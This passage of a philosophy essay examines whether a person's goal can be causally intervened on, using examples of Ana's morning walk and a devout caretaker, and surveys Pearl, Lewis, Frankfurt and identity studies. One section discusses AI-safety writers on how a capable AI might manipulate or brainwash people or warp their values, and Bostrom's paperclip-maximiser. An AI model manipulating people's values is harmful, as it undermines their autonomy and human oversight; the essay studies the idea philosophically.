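Pearl counts sex as a cause because other variables, such as hormones and height, respond to it. This reasoning works if the variable is distinct from the things that respond to it. Kohler-Hausmann doubts that we have such a variable for race, so repeating that the do-operator applies to every variable doesn't answer her.

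The résumé experiment's method doesn't work for Ana's goal. An experimenter could convince Ana's friends that she wants a book and see what they do, but Ana's direction doesn't depend on what they think she wants.

A version of Kohler-Hausmann's worry does apply to goals. Perhaps wanting a book partly consists in being ready to go where the books are. If so, we can't change the wish without changing the readiness, and "if she had wanted a book, she would have been ready to go to the bookshop" is true by definition. But someone can be ready to go without going. On a school day, the Ana with a daughter could want a book and still turn left. A passing aim is therefore distinct enough from the walk to cause it.

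Lasting values are harder to intervene on. The caretaker's faith may consist partly in praying, keeping fasts and seeing the church as a holy place. If we hold all of that fixed and replace only her faith, it is unclear what we have replaced.

### Setting the odds, and giving a push

Goal resampling may look stranger than setting a goal to a single value, but in form it is the same as a randomised trial. The coin toss in a drug trial doesn't set everyone's dose to 20 milligrams. It imposes a distribution, in which each patient gets the drug with probability 0.5. This is a stochastic intervention, and Spirtes and Scheines define manipulation in this way from the start. If Q is the reference distribution and *g* stands for a goal, then

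P(left after resampling) = Σ<sub>*g*</sub> Q(*g*) × P(left | do(goal = *g*))

The symbol Σ means that we add up the terms for all the goals. Each term involves an ordinary intervention, so resampling is only as clear as those interventions are. If "wants a book" is ambiguous, the average is ambiguous too. Spirtes and Scheines also allow the new distribution to include values that never occur in the population. This causes no problem in the algebra, but it means that Q can include goals that the person could never have had.

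A soft intervention shifts a variable without removing the influence of its usual causes. For example, researchers might give people random amounts of money on top of what they earn. The recipients' jobs still affect their incomes, so the gift doesn't meet condition M1, but chance alone determines its size.

Most real influences on goals are like this. Suppose the friend tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to phone Ana about the novel, and that a call lowers the probability that she wants coffee from 0.9 to 0.7 on cold mornings and from 0.3 to 0.1 on warm ones.

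| | Probability that Ana turns left | Probability of a coat when she turns left |
|---|---|---|
| No call | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| The friend calls | 0.4 | 0.875 |
| We draw her goal from Q, with coffee and a book equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 |

After a phone call, Ana still wants coffee mostly when it is cold, which is not true after resampling. But the call changes her goal on only 20% of mornings, when she was already close to wanting a book, so we learn nothing from it about a freezing morning when she is set on coffee. Similarly, a sermon or an advertisement may change the minds of people who were wavering without showing us what the caretaker would do with a goal that no sermon could give her.

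Even so, a soft intervention can expose the mistake about the school run. If the friend phones the Ana with a daughter, she will say more often that she wants a book, but she will turn left just as often as before. The observer could learn this without anyone fully controlling what she wants.

We can also use different influences to test whether "wants a book" is like a drug dose. Pearl gives a formula for an influence I that affects the outcome only through the variable we are interested in. For Ana it is

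P(left | do(I)) = Σ<sub>*g*</sub> P(*g* | do(I)) × P(left | do(goal = *g*))

After a call she wants coffee with probability 0.4, so she should turn left with probability 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4. If she turned left on only 30% of those mornings, Pearl would suspect that the call had a side effect. The call might also have produced an unusual kind of wish for a book, as the cholesterol example suggests. If the results for calls, leaflets and shop windows all fitted the formula, we would have good evidence that these differences don't affect which way she turns.

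### Where goals fit in

Pearce and Vandenbroucke, in *Educational note*, divide the causes that epidemiologists study into events, states that we can modify and states that we can't. Ana's wish for coffee is a state that many things can modify, while a lasting value may be impossible to modify. The table compares both with the earlier cases, using the first three senses of "natural".

| What we change | Is its effect well defined? | Can it change separately? | Could it really change? |
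|---|---|---|---|
| Drug dose | Yes, very nearly | Yes, in a trial with dummy pills | Yes |
| Total cholesterol | For some effects only | Only by changing HDL or LDL | Yes |
| Obesity | Disputed | Not by any ordinary method | Yes |
| Race | Disputed | Disputed, though perceived race can | Doubtful |
| A passing aim | For simple behaviour, usually | Often, for simple behaviour | Yes |
| A lasting value | Often unclear | Rarely | Depends on the person |

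A passing aim therefore compares well with several variables that scientists already use. For a simple effect such as Ana's direction, it may work better as a variable than total cholesterol does in the heart disease example. In general, how well it works also depends on how closely it is tied to her beliefs and to whatever gave her the aim.

This supports the claim that intervening on a goal is no less natural than *some* accepted interventions. But the support is only as strong as the case for accepting those interventions. Even if they agreed that goals are just like obesity, Hernán and Taubman could conclude that both need a better-specified intervention, while Pearl could conclude that both are fine.

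The second step of the argument is a stronger claim, that an intervention on a goal is no less natural than *any* other, including a drug dose that depends on a coin toss. A nurse can give a patient the drug, but nobody can give Ana a desire so directly. Researchers could toss a coin and tell her to fetch either coffee or a book, but the toss would determine her instructions rather than her goal, and she might follow them only because she was being paid. This difference may be too small to matter for the direction she takes on an ordinary morning. But a drug dose is a poor comparison for the caretaker's case, because we don't yet know what else about her would have to change before she could want her church to burn.

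## What else has to change when a person's goal is changed?

Ana can stop wanting coffee and start wanting a book without becoming a noticeably different person. But to want the book, she still has to know what a book is, expect to find time to read it, and care about it more than about whatever else she could do with her morning. Something must also have caused the new desire. Anyone who imagines her with a different goal has to decide what to assume about these beliefs, desires and causes. The earlier model of Ana left out her other beliefs and desires, so most of these decisions didn't arise.

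### Beliefs and habits that go with a desire

Many philosophers of mind, including Davidson, are holists. They think a desire's identity depends partly on how it fits with the person's beliefs, habits and other desires. One reason is that no desire leads to any particular behaviour by itself. A man who wants to stay dry will take an umbrella only if he thinks it might rain, thinks umbrellas keep rain off, and doesn't care more about looking carefree. If we took away enough of these beliefs, we would have no grounds for saying that he wants to stay dry.

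According to the most extreme holism, a desire depends on every other state of a person's mind, so nobody could change one desire without changing all the other states too. But this would also mean that Ana had a slightly different wish for coffee whenever she learned a fact about Peru, and that no two people could want the same thing. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raise objections like these in *Holism* (1992). It is easier to accept a more moderate view, on which Ana needs some beliefs about books before she can want one, but many different sets of beliefs would do.

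Some of the changes that come with a new goal are effects of that goal. Once Ana wants a book, she starts thinking about which novel to buy and remembers that she has no cash. A surgical intervention allows these changes because they come about through the goal. The beliefs she needs in order to want a book are a harder problem. If Ana had never heard of books, making her want one would also require teaching her what they are, and she might well learn where they are sold in the process.

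Experimental psychologists tend to overlook these connections. They explain behaviour on the model of manipulation. In *Causes, Kings, and Interventions*, van Geert and de Ruiter (2022) point out that this model assumes researchers can isolate the factor behind a specific effect and that influence runs only from cause to effect. Ana's reading might not fit these assumptions. Wanting a book takes her to the shop, and an hour among the shelves makes her want more books. A model of how she became a keen reader over ten years has to include this loop, though a model of a single morning can leave it out because she wants the book before she goes to the shop.

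Changing a passing aim, then, requires few other changes, and it hardly matters which ones we choose. Ana may want the book because of a review or because she has a long train journey tomorrow, and she turns right in either case. The devout caretaker's goal is much harder to change. To make her want her church to burn, we have to decide what happens to her faith. We could remove it, but people who lose their faith mostly stop going to church, so we would have to add a grievance as well. Or we could leave her faith alone and give her a new belief, perhaps that soldiers are about to use the building as a prison and that God would rather it burned.

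These two women would do different things with the paraffin. The one with the grievance might light it straight away. The believer would first carry out the altar cloths and make sure nobody was inside, and if the soldiers turned back, she would fill the lamps as usual. So "if she had wanted the church to burn" has no definite consequence until we say what else is different about her. Total cholesterol raised a similar problem, because its effect depended on the mixture, but here most of what we have to specify lies outside the goal.

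### Changing one state of mind at a time

On Woodward's account, a wish causes an action if changing the wish in the right way would change the action. Campbell (2007), in *An interventionist approach to causation in psychology*, finds that much of psychology fits this account well, and asks what it implies for three questions: what makes a causal relation psychological and not merely biological, how reasons can be causes, and whether looking for psychological causes has to mean looking for mechanisms. The account is attractive on the last question because we could find out that Ana's wish affects her direction by changing the wish and watching where she goes, without knowing anything about her neurons.

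Changing a wish in the right way is difficult because a surgical intervention suspends the wish's usual causes, which in a sensible person include her reasons for having it. According to Kaiserman (2018), in *Interventionism and mental surgery*, Campbell concluded that surgery on a psychological state would suspend the person's rational autonomy, and that the interventionist account therefore needs amending before it can apply to psychology.

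Suppose Ana is at her front door and wants a book, though nothing led her to want one. Nobody has recommended one, she has no journey planned, and she still wants it when she remembers the unread pile beside her bed. She might ignore the wish and go for coffee anyway. That would show only that she ignores a wish when she can't see the point of it, not that wanting a book makes no difference to where she goes. The friend's phone call avoids this problem because it gives her a reason to want the book, but it is only a soft intervention.

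Deep brain stimulation comes closer to changing a goal surgically. Surgeons implant electrodes that pass a current through a small region of the brain. In 2014, Mariska Mantione and colleagues described a man who had received this treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder and some months later developed a passion for the songs of Johnny Cash. He had never been a great music lover, and the passion disappeared when the stimulator's battery ran down. Nobody had chosen this taste for him, and it was not the only change, since the treatment had also reduced his anxiety and lifted his mood.

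Roskies (2015), in *Agency and intervention*, considers whether such treatments threaten agency, either in a particular patient or in general. She sees no evidence so far that they undermine our general idea of a responsible agent, though that doesn't settle how they affect individual patients. The Johnny Cash fan seems to have remained a fairly ordinary agent where music was concerned, since he bought the records because he liked the songs. A desire can have a very odd origin and still combine with a person's beliefs in the usual way, which suggests that Campbell's worry applies to some direct interventions but not all.

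Campbell later gave imagination a larger role in how we know about mental causes. According to *Causation in Psychology by John Campbell*, a review of his 2020 book, he draws on the psychiatrist Karl Jaspers, who distinguished observing regularities in patients from understanding "by empathy how one psychic event emerges from another". On this view, we find out why someone did something by taking up her point of view in her particular circumstances and following her mind from one state to the next, without needing a general law. If that is right, imagining can be evidence about causes and not just about the person doing the imagining. But we have to imagine how one state would lead to the next. We can easily follow Ana from a friend's praise to a wish for the novel. With the caretaker, we can picture the wish and still not see how she would come to have it, and it's hard to know whether there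 is no way she could or we have just failed to imagine one.

Eronen (2020), in *Causal discovery and the problem of psychological interventions*, argues that psychological interventions are usually what philosophers call fat-handed, meaning that they change several states of mind at once. Researchers can decide which students get feedback on their work, because feedback is outside the students' heads, but they can't directly decide which patients have negative thoughts. To find out whether negative thoughts cause anxiety, they have to say or do something to the patients, which can affect more than those thoughts. Cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia, for instance, may restrict the time patients spend in bed while also trying to change how they think about sleep.

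Psychological interventions are usually also soft. Eronen's 2018 version of the paper said that there were no conceptual tools for drawing causal conclusions from interventions that are both fat-handed and soft. The published paper says, more cautiously, that nobody knows how much we can learn from such interventions.

A comparison can sometimes help separate the effect of a new goal from the effect of whatever produced it. Suppose Ana hums on 40% of mornings, but on 70% of the mornings when her friend phones about the novel and leaves her wanting it. Either the wish or the chat might be making her hum. So the friend tries calls that are just as friendly but never mention books, and Ana hums on 65% of those mornings. The chat seems to account for most of the increase. But this assumes that both kinds of call cheer Ana up equally, and checking that requires measuring how cheerful she is.

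Eronen thinks measurement in psychology is usually too poor for this. *A systematic review of the psychological distance of climate change* (2022), which cites him, gives some support. It covers experiments that try to make climate change feel nearer or more remote. When the experimenters checked whether they had changed that feeling, they often found they hadn't.

He raises a further problem about individuals. To show that one thing causes another, researchers have to hold everything else fixed. With people, they can realistically do this only for groups, by making sure the groups are alike on average. Suppose a campaign makes 100 of Ana's neighbours want a book instead of coffee, and 60 more of them turn right than before. It may be that 60 follow their wishes and 40 are on the school run. We can't tell from the total which kind Ana is, and we need to know that to say what she would have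 done.

Eronen suggests, among other things, looking for patterns that are robust but not causal. "Ana goes left when she wants coffee" is one such pattern if we don't know about her daughter. It is good enough for a café owner, but not for working out which way Ana would have gone if she had wanted something else. Still, Eronen's argument is about what researchers can discover, and Ana's wish could have a definite effect that nobody had managed to measure. A call that cheers Ana up may also be a good way to study which way she goes, even though it is a poor way to study her humming.

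Michael Baumgartner's 2009 objection is broader, because it applies even to perfect instruments. Most philosophers think that Ana can't change her mind without some change in her brain. Anything that changes her wish therefore also changes its physical basis, which has its own effects on her legs. We can't hold the brain state fixed while we change the wish, so by Woodward's original conditions no intervention on the wish is possible, and the wish causes nothing. Woodward replied by amending the conditions so that we hold fixed only what could vary independently of the thing we are changing. For example, a study of total cholesterol needn't hold HDL and LDL fixed, since the total couldn't then change. Baumgartner has since argued that no evidence could show that the wish has effects beyond those of its physical basis. He may be right, but a similar doubt arises about total cholesterol and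 anything else that depends on smaller parts, so it gives us no special reason to avoid intervening on goals.

### The cold morning and the coat

Changing a person's goal also raises the question of whether to change what led to it. When we saw Ana in her coat and used surgery to set her goal to a book, the weather stayed cold and she kept the coat. If we instead infer the weather afresh from the new goal, the day is warm with probability 0.875, and she has probably left the coat at home.

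People can reason either way, as David Lewis showed in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979) with an example from P. B. Downing. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask so soon after a quarrel. So if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack, who is generous, would help him. Lewis thought we normally assume the quarrel still happened and conclude that Jack would refuse. We can be talked into dropping that assumption, but then we tend to use phrases like "would have to have been".

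His theory of closest worlds was meant to explain this preference. When we judge how close a world is to ours, avoiding large, widespread violations of our laws of nature matters most. Matching actual history exactly over as much of space and time as possible comes next, followed by avoiding even small violations. Rough resemblance in particular facts matters little or not at all. So the closest world in which something different happens usually matches ours until shortly beforehand, departs from it through a small, local violation, and then follows our laws again. Lewis suggested that for President Nixon to press the button that launches the missiles, a few extra neurons would have to fire in his brain.

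In Ana's case too, a change in a few neurons would probably be enough to change her goal. As she ties her shoes, she remembers a novel she has been meaning to read. The frost and the coat are already there, so they stay. Making the morning warm would take either an enormous violation of natural law overnight or a departure from actual history days earlier, and both count against a world in Lewis's ranking. His account therefore gives the same result as surgery for the coat, but it also gives a reason for keeping the weather, whereas surgery keeps the weather only because it lies upstream of the goal in our model.

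It is much less clear that changing a few neurons would be enough for the caretaker. Her attachment to the church may involve memories, habits and friendships built up over fifty years. To give her, in the minute before she opens the door, a settled wish to see it destroyed, we might need to make a great many changes in her brain at once, which begins to look like a large violation. It might then be better to depart from history much earlier, perhaps in her childhood. But a woman who had lived those fifty years differently might not be the caretaker, or be anywhere near the church with a can of paraffin. We can't work out from Lewis's theory how large the necessary change would be, and we can't yet learn it from neuroscience either.

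Julius von Kügelgen, Abdirisak Mohamed and Sander Beckers worked out the mathematics of the other way of reasoning in *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2023). Pearl replaces an equation and keeps the background factors that he has inferred. They keep all the equations and let the background factors change until the equations produce the imagined fact. This requires an extra ingredient, a distribution P<sub>B</sub>(u* | u), which gives the probability that the background factors would have been u* when they were actually u. The calculation has three steps:

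1. Use what we observed and what we are imagining to infer the actual and the alternative background factors together.
2. Average over the actual factors, which leaves a distribution for the alternative ones.
3. Put the alternative factors through the original equations.

For Ana, the background factors are the weather and her mood. Suppose each independently keeps its actual value with probability 0.5 and is otherwise redrawn at random. We saw her in her coat, turning left, so the actual morning was cold and her mood was below 0.9. The alternative morning is cold with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. To want a book on a cold morning, she needs a mood of 0.9 or above. Her actual mood was lower, so this requires a redraw and has probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The probability that the alternative morning is cold and she wants a book is therefore 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.0375.

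The alternative morning is warm with probability 0.25, and then a mood of 0.3 or above is enough. Two thirds of the moods below 0.9 already meet this condition, so the probability of a sufficient mood is 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.683. Multiplying this by 0.25 gives 0.171. The probability that Ana is still wearing her coat is therefore 0.0375 / (0.0375 + 0.171) = 0.18, although other choices give different answers.

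| How we imagine Ana wanting a book that morning | Probability that she has her coat on |
|---|---|
| We replace the equation for her goal | 1 |
| We draw the weather and her mood afresh | 0.125 |
| Each keeps its actual value with probability 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Each keeps its actual value with probability 0.9 | 0.22 |
| The weather stays as it was, and we draw only her mood afresh | 1 |

Making both factors more stable raises the probability of the coat surprisingly little, and never above about 0.23. For Ana to want a book, the weather or her mood has to change, and a warm day explains the wish far better than a mood she is in one morning in ten. To keep the coat by backtracking, we have to treat the weather as much harder to change than her mood, which is roughly what Lewis does with his few neurons. Even then, backtracking differs from surgery because it puts Ana in an unusual mood. If that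 mood also makes her less likely to greet her neighbour, we have to change the greeting too.

Under backtracking, resampling a person's goal can oddly change other things even when the goal stays the same. Suppose Ana's resampled goal is coffee, which she already wanted. If each factor keeps its value half of the time, she would be without her coat with probability 0.1, because the weather can change even though her goal hasn't. Under surgery, she would keep her coat.

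Which method is better depends on what we want to know. To find out what Ana's goal does, we should keep the weather the same. Otherwise we might think the goal made her leave her coat at home, when she left it because it was warm. If we want to know what kind of morning it would have been, we should let the weather change. Goal resampling uses surgery, so we can use it to learn what goals do, but not much about the lives of the people who have them. This hardly matters for a wish that lasts an hour, but when we ask about a religious conviction, the person's life may be most of what we want to understand.

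### Does wanting have a cause?

If we asked people to imagine Ana wanting a book, few would think about the weather. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of future brain-like AI systems, offers a possible explanation in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026). He was looking for a definition of manipulation that such a system could use, and he argues that we ordinarily think of wanting as having no upstream cause.

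On Byrnes's account, we see something as alive when its behaviour seems unpredictable by nature, and not merely because we lack information. If we can't predict the details of its behaviour but can predict the result, we say it wants that result. We don't know exactly how someone's hand will move towards a coffee mug, but we expect her to end up drinking the coffee. The explanation then seems to start with her wanting the coffee. When we do find a cause for a want, we feel that it takes away some of the person's agency. Byrnes says he might see himself as partly a puppet of ghrelin, a hunger-causing hormone that an empty stomach releases.

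Our judgments about manipulation follow the same pattern. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the event back through Ahmed to Bob's wish and stop there, although that wish has causes too. People's deepest desires depend on their biology and circumstances, which others can change, so Byrnes concludes that the better we can model someone, the less coherent it becomes to say that they are expressing their agency. When we balance a pile of rocks, we don't ask whether we are letting the rocks be themselves, and he expects a sufficiently capable AI to come to see people in much the same way.

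Max Harms, whose account of power opened this discussion of goals, replied in the comments that wanting doesn't need any magic. In control theory, a system controls for something if it pushes the difference between the actual value and a target towards zero, as a thermostat does with temperature. This description remains true even if we can explain what made the system control for that. Byrnes accepts that precise notions like this one exist and overlap with the everyday notion, but denies that they capture everything people mean. He mentions that in 1984 Dennett defended a kind of free will compatible with determinism, then wrote in a new preface in 2015 that it might have been better to abandon the term. Harms agrees that the everyday notion is a mess but thinks most of it would remain after some repairs.

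Harms also separates what people value from what they are trying to do at the moment. If someone tells him a shop is closed, he changes his plan but not his values. Harrowing stories about the suffering of pigs might change how much he cares about pigs, and he would not want an AI to do that to him uninvited. By this standard, the caretaker who believes soldiers are coming has only a new plan, while the caretaker with the grievance has new values. The line is not always clear, because beliefs and desires are entangled, as Byrnes points out. Harms also worries that an AI could warp his values by telling him a series of true facts.

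Abram Demski, who also works on the theory of agents, replied with a definition of agency that depends on the observer. He calls it Vingean agency, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. A system is an agent from someone's perspective if that person can predict the outcome of its actions better than the actions themselves. A novice can't predict a chess grandmaster's next move, but would gladly copy it if he were trying to win from the same position. Demski accepts that such agents disappear as the observer's powers of thought become unlimited, though that needn't make them unreal for the rest of us. Byrnes compares the idea to temperature, which is useful only to people who can't track every particle. But he objects that it doesn't help identify manipulation, because someone whom an AI had brainwashed into wanting paperclips could pursue them cleverly and still be a Vingean agent.

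Demski's answer draws on the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's principle that, roughly, we should trust our own future opinions. The principle has exceptions, such as opinions we will have when drunk. Demski calls a change of mind legitimate if the principle holds for it and illegitimate if it doesn't. Many people refuse to try heroin, although they expect they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't trust the change it would make in them. He acknowledges that these are labels and not yet a theory of what makes a change legitimate. But the labels apply to goals that have causes. Ana could trust a wish for a book that came from a good review and distrust one that came from an electrode.

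The claim that agency becomes less coherent as our models improve confuses what an observer thinks might happen with how a person's action depends on her goal. An observer who knew both the weather and Ana's mood would have no epistemic alternatives left. But Ana's direction would still depend on her goal by the same equation, so she would have turned right if she had wanted a book. Pearl's procedure begins by inferring the background factors, so better knowledge of them makes its answer more precise. Byrnes's argument is stronger against ideas like manipulation, which require a distinction between causes that leave a person in charge and causes that don't. A complete list of the causes of Ana's wish wouldn't tell us how to draw that distinction.

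Surgery doesn't repeat the mistake that he describes, although cutting every arrow into the goal can make it look like a wish that came from nowhere. It sets the goal's causes aside for one calculation, by changing a copy of the model and leaving the original as it was. In the original, learning that Ana wants coffee still makes a cold day more likely. Someone who really believed that her goals had no causes would expect her to want coffee as often on warm mornings as on cold ones, so they could infer nothing about the weather from learning that she wanted it. Similarly, an epidemiologist who imagines a world without smoking isn't denying that tobacco advertising works.

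But people can't set aside causes they never thought of. If a model has no arrows into Ana's goal, there are no arrows to cut, and learning her goal has the same consequences as setting it. The observer who didn't know about the school run was in this position. It is uncertain whether most people are in it most of the time. The evidence for Byrnes's account of everyday thinking is largely introspective, and one commenter who grew up in a Western culture says he sees his choices both as his own and as predictable in principle. If the account is right, we easily imagine other people's goals changing partly because we overlook what produced the goals they have. An observer who had asked why Ana wanted coffee only on some mornings might have found out about her daughter.

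## Are there goals that a particular person could not have had?

Ana could easily have wanted a book, and we can at least describe lives that might have led the caretaker to want her church to burn. But some goals may be impossible for a person whatever her life had been like. A goal might make so little sense that nobody could have it. Another goal might be possible for other people but not for her, because a woman who had it would be someone else.

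### Wanting a saucer of mud

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe tests the idea that people can want anything at all. Someone who hears you say "I want a saucer of mud" will probably ask what for. If you reply that you just want it, and not for any purpose, a patient listener will try to find out what you see in it. Perhaps the mud is a symbol, or feels pleasant, or you would like to have something of your own. If you reject every suggestion, the listener no longer understands what you mean by "want".

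*On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) identifies two requirements in Anscombe's view. You must see something good about what you want, and it must really be one of the many forms of good, even if you are wrong that what you want has it. Suppose a man wants mud because he thinks it will cure his rheumatism. It won't, but we understand him because health is a real good. We would not understand him if he said only that the mud is brown.

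Some very perverse goals pass this test. Anscombe considers Milton's Satan, who makes evil his good. If we ask him what is good about that, he can answer that he stays free by refusing to submit. The caretaker with a grievance passes too, since she wants revenge. So the test rules out few objects of desire, and mostly requires that we know what the person sees in them. This is similar to the problem with "wants a book", which had no definite effect on Ana's direction until we said what the book was for.

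Philosophers call the general view the guise of the good. *Guise of the Good* (Tenenbaum 2013) describes it as the view that people in some way regard whatever they desire or pursue as good. A more radical version adds that whatever people regard as good can move them. Warren Quinn gave the view some support in 1993 with an imaginary man who turns on every radio he finds switched off. The man doesn't want to hear music or news, or to avoid silence. Quinn argued that this urge gives him no reason to turn on a radio, so an ordinary desire must be more than a tendency to act.

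Critics reply that people often want things without seeing any good in them. Michael Stocker pointed out in 1979 that someone in despair may see clearly what would be good and not want it, and that people sometimes want to do harm because it is harmful. David Velleman argued in 1992 that to desire something is to regard it as something to bring about, which needn't involve regarding it as good. A defender can answer that a self-destructive man thinks he deserves to suffer, and so sees some good in suffering. But if anything a person pursues counts as seeming good to that person, the thesis rules out no desires. Yao's *The Undesirable & the Adesirable* (2019) argues that the thesis has to restrict what human beings can find desirable, and can't be a purely formal requirement. She understands an intelligible desire as one that others could respond to with attitudes like resentment or gratitude.

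However this debate ends, the man with the radios fits an agent model well. We can predict that he will look for a socket, and buy batteries if there isn't one. We can also predict what he would do if he had an urge to turn radios off instead. Goal resampling needs only this kind of prediction. If Anscombe is right, there are some goals we could draw for which we could predict the person's movements but not understand their wishes.

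### Any goal at all

David Hume held that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched is not going against reason. He thought we can use reason to discover that a thing doesn't exist or that a plan won't work, but not that an ultimate goal is mistaken. But a preference can contain no error and still be one that no human being could have. So it doesn't quite follow from Hume's view that anyone could in principle desire anything, as many of his followers conclude.

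The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended a similar idea, the orthogonality thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An artificial intelligence could be brilliant at all three and care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach or making paperclips. The phrase "more or less" allows for exceptions, such as goals too complicated for a simple mind to hold.

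Bostrom points out that his thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view. A being that cared only about paperclips might be irrational, as some philosophers would say, but it could still plan well. Anscombe might deny that it wanted paperclips at all until it could say what was good about them. Bostrom could accept that too, because his thesis requires only that the being pursue paperclips effectively.

The thesis is also about which agents are possible, not what any particular agent could have been like. If it is true, there could be a brilliant planner who wants the caretaker's church to burn, but it doesn't follow that the caretaker could have been that planner.

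### What Luther could not do

In April 1521, Martin Luther appeared before Emperor Charles V at Worms and refused to take back his writings. According to legend, he said "Here I stand. I can do no other." Forell (1988), in *Luther and Christian Liberty*, thinks he probably never said "Here I stand", but philosophers still use the line as an example of an inability that we don't regard as a defect. *Here I Stand. About the Weight of Personal Practical Necessity* discusses how the inability even seems to give the decision weight.

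Luther was physically able to say "I recant". Frankfurt (1982), in *The importance of what we care about*, argued that he lacked the will to say it, and called this constraint volitional necessity. Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, contrasts what is inconceivable, because it breaks the laws of logic, with what is unthinkable, because we could not bring ourselves to do it. Hume's man, who prefers the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger, makes no mistake in logic. We would call him crazy because he is ready to make a choice that we couldn't make under any circumstances. Someone may even judge that she ought to do something unthinkable and then find that she can't go through with it.

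An addict may be just as unable to resist a drug, but he submits to his craving unwillingly, whereas a person who loves something wholeheartedly endorses the love that constrains her. *Book Review*, a LessWrong summary of Frankfurt's essays, explains that she doesn't typically feel that something has overcome her will. There may be steps that would end her love, but she can't bring herself to take them. The caretaker, for example, would refuse a pill that would make her indifferent to her church.

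Frankfurt also separates having a desire from having a goal. He imagines discovering, out of nowhere, a desire to kill the son he loves. The desire is real, but it horrifies him, and he denies that it gives him even a weak reason to kill him. If a surgeon gave the caretaker a desire to burn her church, she might be just as horrified. On this account, she would have a new and unwelcome impulse but the same goals. To change her goals, the surgeon would also have to change what she could accept in herself.

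Frankfurt thinks that some of these constraints bind all of us. He claims that no rational person could, in any possible circumstances, pursue death, disability or misery for its own sake, although people do accept them for the sake of other things. His main evidence is that we couldn't make sense of anyone who loved them. But that is evidence about what we can understand, and Frankfurt himself says that loving them involves no contradiction and that the human will could conceivably have been different. He also counts anyone who did love them as irrational, which already implies that no rational person does.

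But he doesn't think our more personal loves are permanent. They depend on our experience and character, and they do change, although we can't change them at will. The caretaker can't now bring herself to want the fire, but that doesn't mean she could never have become someone who wanted it.

Luther's own life supports this. By the usual account of his speech, he said he would not recant unless someone convinced him by Scripture or clear reasoning. So he named a condition under which he would have recanted while still wanting to obey God. He had also once found defying the pope as unthinkable as he later found recanting. In 1545 he recalled that he had been so devoted that he would gladly have helped to kill people who refused to obey the pope.

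*Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity* challenges Frankfurt on different grounds. It attributes to him the argument that without limits on what we can care about, our decisions would be arbitrary and our will too empty to be our own. It argues instead that we can form cares of our own while remaining free to form others. If so, a person can have a character even if no goal is unthinkable for them, and we have less reason to assume that everyone has unthinkable goals.

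Bernard Williams described a related limit in "Moral Incapacity" (1993). Someone who can't swallow an oyster may try and fail, but someone who is morally incapable of betraying a friend thinks about what to do, concludes "I can't," and doesn't try. If she did try, she might well succeed, but then we would say that she had been capable of it after all. Williams's claim is about what someone with her character could do knowingly, so the caretaker could still burn down the church by accidentally knocking over a lamp.

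Williams also wrote about ground projects, which are commitments that give a person a reason to go on living. Frankfurt objects that this describes only people who are seriously depressed. He says most of us look for worthwhile projects because we intend to go on living and don't want to be bored. But even if Williams is right, a woman who loses her ground project is still the same person, though she has lost her reason to go on living.

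Christine Korsgaard comes closer to saying that a person could not will certain things and still be herself. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argues that we value ourselves under descriptions, such as being someone's friend or a member of a faith, and that a person who violates the most important of these is no longer who she was. She means this in a practical sense. A caretaker who burned down her church might feel that her old self was dead, but she would still be the person who set the fire, and the police would be right to arrest her.

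| | What is impossible | What is still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt on the unthinkable | Willing the act with the will she has | Having developed a different will |
| Williams on moral incapacity | Doing it knowingly with the character she has | Doing it by accident, or having had a different character |
| Williams on ground projects | Having a reason to go on without the project | Having lived for another project |
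| Korsgaard on practical identity | Being the person she values being while willing it | Being the same human being |

None of these impossibilities rules out that the caretaker could have had the other goal if her life had gone differently. They do mean that she couldn't have had it with exactly the same will, character and view of herself.

### Which changes make someone a different person?

Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, tested which psychological changes people think alter who someone is. In their first study, 148 Americans read about Jim, an accountant who receives replacement brain tissue after a car crash. Each participant read either that Jim was unchanged or that he had lost one mental capacity, then rated whether he was still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average rating was 2.3 if nothing had changed, 2.7 if he could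 no longer recognise objects, 3.7 if he had lost his memories, 3.7 if he had lost all his desires, and 4.8 if he had lost his moral conscience.

Another 209 people considered pills that would each permanently remove one trait. They rated how much each pill would change who someone was, from 0% (the same person as before) to 100% (someone completely different). The average rating was 61% for moral traits, 52% for other personality traits, 40% for desires and preferences, 39% for memories and 38% for perception. The ratings for individual traits are more useful than these averages for thinking about goals.

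| What the pill removes | How much the person changes |
|---|---|
| Empathy for the suffering of others | 64% |
| Religious piety | 52% |
| Wanting to be a doctor | 36% |
| Enjoyment of a favourite food | 28% |
| Knowing how to ride a bike | 20% |

Moral traits also ranked first when people judged which traits a soul would take into a new body, which would survive reincarnation, and which would most alter an old friend they hadn't seen for 40 years. In the old-friend study, becoming cruel scored 71% and coming to hate gardening scored 19%. These results suggest that people would think Ana hardly different if she wanted a book, but would think a caretaker considerably changed if she had lost her faith, and even more so if she had become cruel.

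Later studies mostly support the finding. Pacific Standard's *Identity Is Lost Without A Moral Compass* describes the same researchers' next study, published in 2015, which surveyed relatives of people with neurodegenerative diseases in order to go beyond hypothetical cases. Relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia, which often affects moral behaviour, were more likely than relatives of people with Alzheimer's disease to feel that the patient had become a stranger. *Investigating the Moral Self* describes work by Jesse Prinz and Nichols in which moral changes for better or worse disrupted identity more than memory loss did. It adds that people who score higher for psychopathic traits give morality less extra weight, or no extra weight.

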